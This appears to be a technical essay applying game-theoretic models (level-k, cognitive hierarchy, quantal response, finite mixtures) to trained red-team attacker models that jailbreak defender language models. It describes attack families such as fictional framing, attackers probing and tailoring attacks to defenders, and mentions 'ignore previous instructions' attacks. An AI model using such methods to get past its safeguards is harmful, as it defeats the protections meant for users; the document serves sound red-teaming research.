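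A larger τ can even lead an attacker to choose C. If τ is 4, level-2 attackers outnumber level-1 attackers two to one, and the level-3 defender guards B. A level-4 attacker then expects a guard on A 52% of the time and on B 46%. This split favors C, where an attack would succeed almost 40% of the time, against 34% for A and 31% for B. The absence of C follows strictly from level-k reasoning in this game, but in a cognitive hierarchy it depends on how the levels are distributed.

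In the models so far, both players choose once and simultaneously, but some attackers exchange many messages with a defender. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin, 2022) extends the cognitive hierarchy model to games with several stages, in which players revise their beliefs about one another's levels after each move. Suppose the A-B-C game lasts two rounds, τ is 1.5, and a level-2 attacker sees what the defender guarded in the first round. If the defender guarded B, the attacker concludes that it is level 0, expects random guarding, and switches to A. If the defender guarded A, the probability that it is level 0 falls from 0.40 to 0.18, and the attacker stays with B. An attacker can therefore change tactics in response to a defender without changing its level.

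### Quantal response

An attacker that picks the best family on average will probably still use the others some of the time. In a quantal response model, the probability of an action rises with its expected payoff. The usual version, the logit, is

P(a) = e^(λu(a)) / Σ_b e^(λu(b))

where u(a) is the expected payoff of action a, the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions, and λ is the precision. When λ is 0 the player chooses uniformly, and as λ grows the choice approaches a strict best response.

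For the level-1 attacker, the payoffs of A, B and C are 0.433, 0.367 and 0.300. With λ = 10, each 0.067 drop in payoff makes an action e^(−0.67) ≈ 0.51 times as likely. The attacker uses A about 56% of the time, B 29% and C 15%. With λ = 50, it would use A 96% of the time.

Level-k's error rate spreads mistakes evenly, so an error rate of 44% would also leave A at 56% but give B and C 22% each. With λ in place of ε, the logit needs no more parameters, but it makes mistakes rarer the more payoff they lose. Fitting it therefore uses information from every attack family, including those the attacker seldom uses.

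Precision depends on the units of payoff. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the predicted choices, but multiplying every payoff by a constant does, as Wright and Leyton-Brown point out. A λ of 10 for success measured from 0 to 1 is the same as a λ of 0.1 for success measured in percentage points. Units are easy to convert, but a change of defender is harder to deal with. If a much stronger defender cut every success rate in the table to a tenth, an attacker that stayed at level 1 with a λ of 10 would look almost random, choosing A, B and C 36%, 33% and 31% of the time.

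The logit's predictions also depend on how the analyst divides attacks into families. Suppose C is fictional framing, and the analyst splits it into novels and screenplays. Both work equally well, and a guard against one also stops the other. The logit treats them as two options and gives each the weight that C had before. The level-1 attacker's predicted share of fictional framing rises from 15% to 26%, and its share of A falls from 56% to 49%. The split would not change a strict best response. The results of a quantal response model, like those of a clustering, can therefore depend on whether the analyst counts Bullwinkel and colleagues' thrillers and crime novels as one family or two.

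### Quantal cognitive hierarchy

The quantal cognitive hierarchy model combines the beliefs of the cognitive hierarchy model with logit responses. Level 0 follows a fixed rule, such as uniform choice. Every higher level computes the average behavior of the levels below it, weighted by g_k, and responds to that average with precision λ. With Poisson-distributed levels, the model has two parameters, τ and λ. d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026) describe it in *ElementaryNet* as the best-performing of the simple models of this kind for predicting how people play new games.

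Noise affects a player's expectations as well as its choices, because each level expects the levels below to be noisy. With λ = 10, a level-1 defender guards A only 45% of the time, B 32% and C 23%. A level-2 attacker with τ = 1.5 then expects a guard on A with probability 0.40, down from 0.73 in the model without noise. That is too low to deter it from A, which it attacks 46% of the time, compared with 34% for B and 20% for C. Its favorite attack is now the same as the level-1 attacker's, whereas without noise it was always B. Raising λ to 20 makes B the favorite again, with 46%. Knowing that an attacker is level 2 is therefore not enough to predict its favorite attack unless the precision is also known.

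Wright and Leyton-Brown call an older, related model quantal level-k. It gives each level its own precision and allows level-2 players to be wrong about the precision of level 1. It has five parameters, and it predicted human choices better than the other published models they compared, but its best-fitting values made little sense. Precision was about 3.1 for level-1 players and 0.18 for level-2 players, so the players who supposedly reasoned further were much less sensitive to payoffs. Level-2 players also acted as if level 1 had a precision of about 0.03, a hundredth of its fitted value.

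One possible explanation is that thinking two steps ahead is hard and makes people careless. Wright and Leyton-Brown investigated another, that real level-2 players respond to a mixture of levels 0 and 1. The model cannot express such a mixture, but a belief that level 1 is very noisy approximates it. Versions with cognitive hierarchy beliefs, a single precision and correct beliefs about that precision predicted better for their number of parameters. The puzzling value for beliefs about level 1 may therefore have come from the model's restrictions. An extra parameter in an attacker's type could likewise improve the fit while measuring something other than what its name suggests.

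The level-0 rule can also add flexibility that is easy to miss. GameNet, a neural network that predicts human choices in games, learns its level-0 behavior from data and adds levels of reasoning on top. d'Eon and colleagues proved that its level-0 component could itself respond to an opponent's likely choice. GameNet had predicted best when all players were assumed to be level 0, but because of this flexibility, that result did not show that people don't reason about each other. When d'Eon and colleagues replaced the component with a network that provably cannot respond in this way, the new model predicted about as accurately as GameNet, and its predictions became significantly worse without the higher levels.

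### Quantal response equilibrium as a rival explanation

Players can depart from Nash equilibrium without underestimating each other. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed a model in which everyone chooses noisily and has correct beliefs about the others' behavior, including the noise. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a pair of mixed strategies in which each is the quantal response to the other. Unlike level-k models, it has no levels and no level-0 strategy to start from. The logit version has one parameter, λ, and approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise disappears.

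In the solution of the A-B-C game for λ = 10, the attacker uses A, B and C with probabilities 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29, and the defender guards them with probabilities 0.47, 0.34 and 0.19. Against that defender, the three attacks succeed 36.4%, 36.5% and 34.3% of the time, and substituting these payoffs into the logit formula reproduces the attacker's probabilities.

The next table compares the predictions for attackers. The two hierarchy models describe a population with all levels present.

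| Model | Parameters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | none | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Logit QRE | λ = 10 | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | τ = 1.5 | 41% | 52% | 7% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | τ = 1.5, λ = 10 | 44% | 34% | 22% |

All three behavioral models predict that attackers choose C less often than in the Nash equilibrium, but for different reasons. In a cognitive hierarchy, attackers avoid C because they are wrong about the defender, whereas in a QRE they know how the defender behaves and C is the worst response by a small margin. An evaluator therefore cannot conclude that an attacker's reasoning is shallow just because it uses C less often than the equilibrium predicts.

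The share of C can still help to decide between the explanations. As λ rises from 0, the share of C in a logit QRE starts at 33%, dips to about 28% and then climbs toward 43%. If both players have the same λ, the share never falls below 27%. If an attacker used C in only 7% of its attacks over a large sample, the logit QRE would fit poorly, while a cognitive hierarchy could explain the result.

This test depends on the logit form. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, start from the general version of the model, in which each action's payoff has a random disturbance and the player chooses the action with the highest disturbed payoff. The logit form follows from one particular assumption about the disturbances. Haile and colleagues prove that if the disturbances only have to be independent, and their distributions can differ across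 actions, a QRE can reproduce any pattern of choices in which every action has some chance of being chosen. A good fit in one game is then no evidence for the model, however many times the players repeat the game. They recommend calculating which outcomes the chosen version allows before interpreting a good fit, as with the range for C above. They also discuss tests that assume the disturbances follow the same rules across related games, so that the model makes falsifiable predictions about the effects of payoff changes.

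Experiments with people have found cases that favor each side. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, had students play 17 matrix games and found that the models fitted about equally well in most of them. One exception has the same feature as C in the attack game. Both players choose among three options, and one of the game's Nash equilibria is for both to take the third. The second option is best against a random opponent, the first is the best reply to the second, and the second is the best reply to the first. Best-response reasoning that starts from random play therefore alternates between the first two options and never reaches the third, yet 63% of the choices were for the third. A QRE predicted 64%. The cognitive hierarchy model fitted best with τ set to zero, which predicts one third for each option. Camerer and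 colleagues had already noted this kind of failure and suggested fixing it by having some level-0 players choose the equilibrium action.

The opposite happened in a version of matching pennies, a two-option game in which one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The experimenters listed one of each player's options twice. Row players chose their unduplicated option 78% of the time. The cognitive hierarchy model predicted 73%. The QRE predicted only 51%, because the logit gave the duplicated option extra weight, as it did with the novels and screenplays.

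Rogers and colleagues also show that the two approaches belong to one family. They let players differ in precision, so that a player's type is its λ. In one version, heterogeneous QRE, everyone knows the true distribution of types. In truncated QRE, players don't take account of opponents above some limit, which rises with their own precision. A cognitive hierarchy is an extreme case of the truncated version, and it takes three steps to get there:

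1. Allow only evenly spaced precisions: 0, γ, 2γ, 3γ and so on. The player with precision 0 chooses at random, like level 0.
2. Let each type recognize all the types below it, in their correct proportions, and none at or above its own.
3. Let γ grow without limit. Every type except the lowest then comes arbitrarily close to a strict best response, and the types differ only in what they believe.

If the types also follow a Poisson distribution, the result is Camerer and colleagues' model. For almost all finite games, the predicted choices converge to those of the cognitive hierarchy as γ goes to infinity.

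Away from that limit, a player's type affects both its beliefs and its noise. In truncated QRE, an attacker that rarely uses C may be fairly insensitive to payoffs, or it may expect less capable defenders than it faces. Precision and beliefs are easier to separate when the defender's behavior is known and varied. For example, if an evaluator tells an attacker that the defender guards at random, and the attacker believes it, the proportions in which the attacker uses A, B and C depend only on λ. Its choices against a defender whose strategy is undisclosed can then show what it expects that defender to do.

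## What a reasoning level means for an attacker made by training

In the A-B-C game, the players' payoffs and beliefs came from the models. Before fitting a type to a real attacker, the analyst has to specify five things: the actions it chooses among, its payoffs, the defender it is assumed to expect, the assumed level-0 behavior, and the unit that counts as one subject.

### Actions, payoffs and subjects

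Nearly every text an attacker produces is different, so someone has to sort the texts into families before the attacker's choices can be counted. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to do this with a published list of 35 tactics. Clustering or hand labeling would also work. Type models therefore depend on the methods they are meant to improve on, and if an attack is put in the wrong family, the data will record a choice the attacker didn't make.

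Two kinds of text should be coded as the same action if every defender resists them equally well, because the game then gives the attacker no strategic reason to prefer either. The action counts also have to include failed attacks, because the attacker chose those too.

A simple payoff is the success rate minus the cost of testing drafts:

u(a, d) = s(a, d) − c × n(a)

Here s(a, d) is the success rate of family a against defender d, n(a) is the number of test queries the family needs, and c is the penalty per query. Suppose family A needs five queries, B and C need one each, and the penalty is two percentage points of success per query. Against a defender that guards at random, A then scores 0.433 − 0.10 = 0.333 and B scores 0.367 − 0.02 = 0.347. A level-1 attacker would use B, and an analyst who left out the penalty would mistake it for a level-2 attacker.

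The payoffs should match what training actually rewarded. OpenAI limits GPT-Red's queries and gives no reward for an attack that breaks the rules. Liu and colleagues also reward their attacker when the defender refuses a harmless request, when a rewritten request keeps its original intent, and when the output follows a set format. Under such rewards, a family with a lower success rate may be the better choice. The success rates also have to come from the attacker under study, because an attacker that writes poor B attacks has good reason to avoid B even when it is unguarded. Measuring these rates takes many trials. With 100 attempts in each of the nine cells of the A-B-C table, the standard error on the 6.7-point gap between A and B would be about 3.6 points, so the data would barely be enough to tell which is the best response to random guarding.

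Tava's attacker writes 1,536 attacks per iteration, but they are all choices by one subject, like repeated choices by one person in an experiment. The same weights can also behave differently under another prompt. OpenAI found that examples or general guidance on strategy readily steer GPT-Red. Behavior also changes during training. In the cloud-defense game of Aref and colleagues, the attacker moved at random about 66% of the time in the first ten rounds and 8% in the last ten. Pooling all 40 rounds would describe a moderately noisy player, unlike the attacker at either stage.

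Separate runs also differ. Tava's co-trained and frozen-defender runs had identical settings and the same seed for their first two iterations, but their attacks already differed in diversity by then. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners. On average, the swapped pairs earned 34% to 72% less reward than the pairs that had trained together, depending on the map. A type is therefore best assigned to one checkpoint under one prompt, and a claim about a training method needs several runs, each counted as one observation.

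### A best response without a belief

The remaining two choices, the expected defender and the anchor, are harder because they assume that the attacker has expectations, and training can produce the same behavior without any. Suppose an attacker starts by using attack families A, B and C equally often against a frozen defender that always guards A. The families succeed 10%, 50% and 40% of the time, for an average of 33%. An algorithm that reinforces attacks with above-average success will make B and C more common. Once A has almost disappeared, the average is about 45%, so C is now below average and the updates favor only B. The attacker ends up with the best response to a guard on A, which a level-2 attacker would also choose, though nothing in the process represented the defender or its reasons.

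If the frozen defender had guarded at random, the same algorithm would have settled on A, the choice of a level-1 attacker. If the defender had guarded A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, C would have been the best attack, with a success rate of 37%, compared with 35% for A and 34% for B. No level-k attacker above level 0 uses C. The learning rule is the same in all three cases, so the label depends entirely on which defender the developer used and may be a record of the attacker's training history.

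*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts learning algorithms by how they deal with other agents. Some, including basic reinforcement learning, ignore the other agents and treat their behavior as part of a stable environment. Others discard old experience as the other agents change, or prepare for a fixed set of opponents. More sophisticated algorithms learn a model of the opponent, or allow for an opponent that is also modeling them.

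Researchers have used different conventions to label such learners. The attacker of Aref and colleagues counts as level 0 because of how it arrived at its policy. *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning* defines a player trained in much the same way against a level-0 opponent as level 1, because of what its policy responds to. Either convention is workable, but a reported level is ambiguous unless the convention is stated.

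### Levels built by design

In *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Wolpert and colleagues wrote the level-0 policies by hand. Their level-0 attacker on the power grid slowly shifts a generator's output, then reverses it sharply when that would push the voltage out of bounds. The level-0 defender corrects the current voltage without looking ahead. The level-1 attacker, trained against this defender, learned to time its swings so that the defender's corrections made them larger. The level-2 defender, trained against that attacker, learned to move out of step with the swings and dampen them. A level-2 attacker did no better than a level-1 attacker.

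The same algorithm produced every level above 0, and only the opponent differed. Lee and colleagues use training to model human reasoning. Their level-2 person imagines a level-1 opponent, and the training run computes the policy that person would choose. *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (Albaba and Yildiz, 2019) reviews later models of this kind, including one with 180 pilots and one with 50 drivers. A red-team attacker, however, was actually trained, so the training run describes its past and not necessarily any reasoning it does now.

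Lee and colleagues also doubt that their model suits players who have already interacted. They expect such players to have fairly accurate beliefs about each other and to behave somewhere between level-k and equilibrium. An attacker that has met the same defender thousands of times is an extreme case of such a player.

Lanctot and colleagues used levels for another purpose, to train agents that cope with unfamiliar partners and opponents. Their deep cognitive hierarchies start from uniformly random play and train each level against a mix of policies from the levels below, weighted by the results of simulated games instead of a Poisson distribution. On the hardest laser-tag map, the loss from swapping partners fell from 72% to 25% with three levels and to 16% with five, but only to 15% with ten.

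Co-training can unintentionally create something like reasoning levels. Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker and defender in turn, freezing one while the other learns. This approximates iterated best response, in which each side keeps responding to the other's latest policy. In the A-B-C game, if the defender starts by guarding at random, the attacker would learn to attack A and the defender would learn to guard it. The attacker would then switch to B, the defender would follow, and the attacker would return to A. If every phase runs until the learner has found its best response, these are the choices of attackers at levels 1, 3 and 5 and defenders at levels 2 and 4. But actual phases last a fixed number of steps, so an attacker may be partway between two of these choices when its phase ends.

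### Testing whether an attacker is strategic

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, propose a definition that avoids guessing at what a player thinks. They treat a player as a rule that takes any game, including everyone's payoffs, and returns probabilities for the player's own actions. The rule is strategic if it meets two conditions:

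- *Other-responsiveness.* There are two games that differ only in the opponents' payoffs and in which the player behaves differently.
- *Dominance-responsiveness.* If an action is better than every alternative in one game, whatever the opponents do, and worse than some alternative in another game, again whatever they do, the player doesn't behave identically in both.

They contrast this with elementary rules, which reduce each outcome to one number, such as the player's own payoff or the sum of all payoffs, and use only those numbers. A technical condition prevents a rule from encoding several payoffs in the digits of one number. They prove that a dominance-responsive rule is strategic exactly when it is not elementary.

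Several elementary rules choose A in the A-B-C game. One picks the attack with the highest possible success rate, which is A at 60%. Another minimizes the largest regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best attack against whichever guard is chosen. The largest regret is 40 points for A and 50 for B or C. The best response to a uniform defender also uses only the attacker's own payoffs. If the level-0 defender guards uniformly at random, a level-1 attacker is therefore nonstrategic by this definition, and strategic behavior starts at level 2. If the level-0 defender responds to its own payoffs, strategic behavior starts at level 1.

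Tava's prompt contains no information about the defender. Once training is over, a change in the defender's incentives can't affect the attacker's behavior, so the attacker is not other-responsive. But we can also apply the definition to the whole training procedure. Suppose a developer raises the defender's reward for being helpful, retrains the defender, freezes it, and then trains an attacker against it. The attacker's payoff table is unchanged, but the new defender may guard differently, which could lead the attacker to a different family. The procedure could then count as strategic even though the attacker it produces does not.

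Equilibrium play wouldn't settle the matter either. Wright and Leyton-Brown note that a player can compute the equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game from its own payoffs. In repeated games, many no-regret learning rules also need only the player's own payoffs. Over time, a player using one of these rules does about as well on average as the best single action would have done. If two such learners played the A-B-C game, their average play would approach the equilibrium mix without either modeling the other. Wright and Leyton-Brown still classify an elementary rule that finds the zero-sum equilibrium as nonstrategic, because it would treat every game as zero-sum.

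Red-team games are usually not quite zero-sum, so an evaluator could tell a trained attacker that the defender now loses more reward for refusing harmless requests, without changing the attacker's own payoffs. If the attacker's mix of families changed more than it does when the evaluator rewords the prompt, that would be evidence of other-responsiveness. Finding no change in a few trials would prove little, because the definition requires behavior to differ in only one pair of games. GPT-Red is a better candidate for this test than Tava's attacker because it starts from a reasoning model and receives information about the defender's task.

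### Training against changing defenders

In GPT-Red's self-play, each iteration samples a task and one of several defenders, and the algorithm updates both sides after the attack. In a smaller run, OpenAI tracked the success rate against one defender and saw it dip whenever the defender learned to resist the current attack, then recover as the attacker found another. The attacks grew more intricate, from commands to ignore previous instructions to text that imitates the defender's own reasoning. But each new attack may only be a response to the latest defender. In the A-B-C game, the same process alternates between A and B indefinitely. An attack can also become more intricate without any further step of reasoning about the opponent.

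The choice of defenders made a large difference. OpenAI found that attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and were more prone to collapse. OpenAI also trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then took the attacks that had beaten one defender and replayed them against the other eight. These attacks often failed to transfer, and OpenAI concludes that the attacker had learned to probe each defender and tailor its attacks.

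If an attacker adapts in this way, an analyst cannot assign it a fixed level from its final attacks alone. Suppose it always tries A first and switches to B if A fails. The same procedure will usually submit B against a guard on A, like a level-2 attacker, and A against a guard on B, like a level-1 attacker. The first draft, written before any feedback, is better evidence of what the attacker expects, and later drafts mostly show how it learns. OpenAI's training discards the intermediate calls to the defender, but an evaluator could keep them.

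Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one language model rewrites a request as an attack, then answers it as the defender. The other attacker in the comparison trained against a fixed defender.

| | Fixed defender | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks using the most common tactic | 86.3% | under 30% |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |
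| Perplexity of attacks under the base model | 8.62 | 24.74 |

The effective number of tactics gives less weight to those the attacker rarely uses. The self-play attacks were much less predictable to the untrained model, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict.

Game theory predicts this kind of contrast even if neither attacker reasons about its opponent. One attack can remain the best response to a fixed defender, but relying on one attack stops working when the defender adapts, and in equilibrium both sides mix their tactics. The self-play attacker's wider range of tactics therefore doesn't show that it reasons more deeply. Self-play alone may not explain that range either, because self-play without private reasoning before each message produced the least diverse attacks of all the versions Liu and colleagues compared.

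In Tava's longer runs, the attacker facing a frozen defender narrowed earlier, as described above, but after 24 iterations the two attackers had kept almost the same share of their original diversity, 0.52 with the frozen defender and 0.55 with co-training. In this setup, a changing defender delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. There was only one run of each kind, and each defender update was small, at about 12 optimization steps, so a defender that learned faster might have kept the attacker more varied.

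### When later attackers beat every earlier defender

OpenAI also tested attackers saved at different points in a self-play run against defenders from throughout that run. Later attackers were almost always better against all of them. This need not mean that the attackers' level rose, either. In the A-B-C game, a level-4 attacker does worse than a level-2 attacker against a level-1 defender. If OpenAI's attackers had been climbing through levels in a game like this one, some later attackers should have done worse than earlier ones against early defenders.

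Growing skill is a simpler explanation. Suppose practice adds 20 percentage points to the success rate of every family against every guard. An attacker that always uses A would then succeed 30% of the time against a guard on A and 80% otherwise, up from 10% and 60%. It would do better against every defender than it did before, with no change in its reasoning level. An attacker that learned to test more families before submitting could improve in a similar way.

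Beating a strong opponent is not evidence of a high level either. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers trained against KataGo, a Go program that beats human professionals. These attackers defeat KataGo but lose to most amateurs, yet they would rank above KataGo if every best responder were one level above its opponent.

*Adversarial Policies* (2019) reports a similar reversal in a simulated game in which one player tries to block another. An ordinary opponent won 47% of its games against the normal victim and 78% against a version that couldn't see its opponent. An attacker trained against the normal victim won 86% of its games against that victim but lost 99% against the blinded version. Which victim is stronger depends on the opponent, so win rates can't rank the players in a single order.

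### Choosing the anchor

Each role needs its own level-0 anchor. The level-0 attacker affects attackers' behavior only from level 2 up, because a level-2 attacker responds to the level-1 defender, which in turn responds to the level-0 attacker. Uniform guarding and the untrained model are natural candidates for the level-0 defender, and there are at least three for the level-0 attacker.

*Uniform choice* is the simplest option and makes studies easier to compare, but it depends on how the analyst divides attacks into families and may not resemble any actual attacker. With Tava's seven families, uniform choice would give hypothetical framing 14% of attacks, whereas the untrained attacker used it in about 5%.

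*The untrained model* can be run and measured, but it fits the idea of level 0 less well when it can already reason about opponents. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, which was already a capable attacker. Calling GPT-5.5 level 0 would ignore any strategic reasoning it already does.

*The most familiar attack* is the attack family that appears most often in some published collection. A level-1 defender that guards against this family is realistic, because developers train defenders on known attacks. The analyst has to pick the collection before looking at the attacker's choices.

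Suppose the untrained model uses A in 15% of its attacks, B in 15% and C in 70%, and B is the most common family in published collections. The three anchors then lead to different predictions.

| Level-0 attacker | Level-1 defender guards | Level-2 attacker uses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | A | B |
| Untrained model | C | A |
| Most familiar attack | B | A |

If the level-0 defender guards uniformly at random, a level-1 attacker uses A in every row. This is the only level-0 assumption that distinguishes level 1 from level 2 in this game.

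The untrained model matters even to an analyst who chooses another anchor, because training leaves traces of it. Tava and Liu and colleagues both penalize the attacker for moving away from its starting model. In an idealized version, the attacker maximizes its expected payoff minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its choice probabilities have moved from the starting ones, p₀. The solution is

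p(a) = p₀(a) e^(u(a)/β) / Σ_b p₀(b) e^(u(b)/β)

This is the logit formula with λ = 1/β, except that it weights each family by its starting share. If λ = 10 and the defender guards at random, the starting shares above give a trained attacker that uses A 36% of the time, B 19% and C 45%. C is still the most common attack even though it has the lowest payoff.

An analyst who used the ordinary logit might conclude that this attacker expects guards on A and B, when it has only kept some of its preferences from before training. Dividing each target's final share of attacks by its starting share corrects for this. The resulting ratios are about 2.4 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.6 for C, which ranks the targets in the same order as their payoffs. Actual training only approximates the formula, but the comparison requires only a sample of attacks from the model before training.

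## Assigning attackers to types with finite mixture models

After the analyst has chosen the actions, payoffs, anchor and subjects, each type predicts how often an attacker will use each attack family. A player that follows a rule still slips occasionally, so an attacker can be misclassified if it is assigned to the type whose predicted action matches what it did. Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025), in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, point out that studies which classify people this way usually rely on very few choices, often two, and mistake slips for a different type. The paper instead uses a finite mixture model, which estimates the types and the rate of slips together.

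### The likelihood and the posterior

Suppose the analyst has several attackers and a list of types. Type k makes up a share π_k of all attackers and uses attack family a with probability p_k(a), which includes an allowance for errors. If attacker i makes the choices y_i1 to y_iT, their likelihood is

L_i = Σ_k π_k × [p_k(y_i1) × p_k(y_i2) × … × p_k(y_iT)]

The product sits inside the sum because an attacker has one type and keeps it for all its attacks. Adding up log L_i over attackers gives the log-likelihood of the whole data set, and the analyst looks for the shares and error rates that make it as large as possible. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability that attacker i is of type k:

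r_ik = π_k × [p_k(y_i1) × … × p_k(y_iT)] / L_i

In the A-B-C game, the predicted family is A for a level-1 attacker and B for a level-2 attacker. Assume that each uses its predicted family 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time, while a level-0 attacker uses each family a third of the time. An attacker makes 30 attempts, 6 with A, 21 with B and 3 with C.

| Type | Log-likelihood | Posterior with equal priors |
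|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 30 ln(1/3) = −33.0 | 0.0002 |
| Level 1 | 6 ln 0.7 + 24 ln 0.15 = −47.7 | below 0.000001 |
| Level 2 | 21 ln 0.7 + 9 ln 0.15 = −24.6 | 0.9998 |

The choices are about 4,400 times as probable under level 2 as under level 0. Even an analyst who started with a prior of 1% on level 2 and 99% on level 0 would end up 98% sure of level 2. But an analyst who classified the attacker by a single attempt would have called it level 1 in 6 cases out of 30.

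### Errors

The 70% was assumed, but analysts usually estimate error rates from the data. The best estimate for level 2 here is 9 errors in 30, or 30%, the same as the assumed value. The best estimate for level 1 is 80%, which describes a "level-1" attacker that mostly avoids A. With that error rate, level 1 fits slightly better than level 0 (−31.6 against −33.0), so it's wise to cap error rates at the point where the predicted action is no more likely than the others.

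The result also depends on the assumed form of the errors. A level-2 attacker expects a guard on A, so it expects C to succeed 40% of the time and A only 10%. If its errors followed the logit rule, it would choose C by mistake much more often than A, but this attacker did the opposite. With the best-fitting precision (λ ≈ 3.3), the model predicts 13% A, 50% B and 36% C, and the log-likelihood falls to −29.5. Level 2 still fits better than level 0, but the likelihood ratio is 32 instead of 4,400. Hahn, Goswami and Mela (2014), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types*, criticize mixture studies in general because likelihood comparisons are sensitive to modeling decisions, such as the error distribution, that have little to do with the theory.

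Sometimes the data suggest a particular form for the errors. In 16 guessing games run by Costa-Gomes and Crawford, many players chose exactly the number predicted for their level, which smooth logit errors can't explain. In *Application: Level-k models*, Bland analyzes these games with a mixed rule that Costa-Gomes and Crawford had also used. Under this rule, the player makes the exact best response with some probability and otherwise follows the logit.

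### Expectation-maximization and Bayesian estimation

With data on many attackers, the analyst can also estimate the share of attackers in each type. Doing this directly is awkward because the estimated shares depend on which attackers belong to which type, and those memberships depend on the shares. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between estimating the memberships and estimating the shares.

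1. *Expectation.* Take the current shares and error rates as given and compute every r_ik.
2. *Maximization.* Set each type's share to the average of its r_ik over all attackers. Then re-estimate its error rate, weighting each attacker's choices by r_ik.

An attacker that is level 2 with probability 0.8 therefore counts as 0.8 of an attacker in the estimate of level 2's share. If 9 of its 30 attempts departed from B, it contributes 7.2 errors and 24 attempts to the estimate of the level-2 error rate. The algorithm repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. No round lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, so analysts run it from several starting points.

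Bayesian mixture models put prior distributions on the shares and error rates and give a range of plausible values for each. In Bland's mixture of levels 1 to 5, an estimated 57% of the guessing-game players are at level 1 (95% interval 47% to 68%) and 25% are at level 2. The estimated shares also serve as the prior for each player's type, which shifts the classification of players with ambiguous choices toward the common types. Giving each player their own precision and probability of responding exactly changes the shares only a little.

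One way to compute such estimates is Gibbs sampling, which replaces the two EM steps with random draws. The sampler draws a type for each subject given the parameters, then draws parameters given the types, and repeats this thousands of times. The fraction of draws in which a subject has a given type estimates the posterior probability that the subject is of that type.

### The number of types

Adding a type never makes the best attainable fit worse, so the analyst needs to penalize extra parameters. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) is −2 ln L + 2q, where L is the maximized likelihood and q is the number of estimated parameters, and the analyst chooses the model with the lowest value. The Bayesian information criterion replaces 2q with q ln n, where n is the sample size. With 10 attackers making 30 attempts each, it isn't obvious whether n is 10, which gives a penalty of 2.3 per parameter,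 or 300, which gives 5.7. Bayesians compare marginal likelihoods, which average the fit over the prior instead of using only the best fit, so parameters that improve the fit in only a small part of their range count against a model.

Cross-validation directly measures how well the model predicts. The analyst fits the model without one attacker, computes the log-likelihood of that attacker's choices, and repeats this for each attacker. Leaving out some of every attacker's attempts is easier, but it instead tests whether a label predicts further behavior from an attacker whose other attempts were used to fit the model.

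### One network is one subject

Counting each of a network's attacks as a separate subject moves the product in the likelihood outside the sum, as if every attack came from a new attacker with its own type. For the 30 attempts above, the best estimate would then be that 93% of attackers are level 2 and 7% are level 1, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. But all 30 attempts came from one attacker, so they can't be used to estimate how common each type is.

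The same mistake exaggerates claims about a training method. Suppose three training runs each produce an attacker that is clearly level 2. Starting from a uniform prior, the analyst can be 95% sure that the method yields level-2 attackers in at least 47% of runs. Treating the three attackers' 90 attempts as 90 level-2 subjects would raise that bound to 97%.

Even the classification of a single attacker can be too confident, because the formula assumes that the attacker's choices are independent once its type is known. Suppose the attacker made five of its 30 attempts on each of six forbidden behaviors and tended to stay with one family per behavior. If choices on the same behavior have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the 30 attempts carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. Dividing the log-likelihoods by 3 lowers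 the posterior for level 2 from 0.9998 to about 0.94. If the attacker always used the same family for all five attempts at a behavior, the posterior would be about 0.84.

### Types from theory

The types in the example came from a theory that specified each type's behavior before anyone looked at the data. *A finite mixture analysis of beauty-contest data using generalized beta distributions* (Bosch-Domènech, Montalvo and colleagues, 2010) did the same with more than 8,500 answers to Nagel's guessing game, where the target was two thirds of the average. Most answers came from newspaper readers, and the rest from students, game theorists and an internet newsgroup. Level 0 was a uniform distribution from 0 to 100. Levels 1 and 2 were flexible, bump-shaped distributions, each 20 points wide and centered on 33.3 and 22.2. The last type, "level infinity", covered the range from 0 to 20 and represented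 people who reason all the way to the equilibrium.

The estimated shares were 31% for level 0, 9% for level 1, 22% for level 2 and 39% for level infinity. They varied widely between groups, with 62% of the game theorists at level infinity but only 4% of students in the laboratory. A starting point of 50 gave a better AIC than a starting point of 100, which agrees with Nagel's conclusion. Adding a level 3 did not improve the AIC.

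The choice of error distribution can change which types a mixture model finds. In an earlier analysis, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues used normal distributions for the errors, and the best model for the newspaper data included a level 3. The more flexible distributions fitted better with one type fewer, and the people formerly classified as level 3 became part of level infinity.

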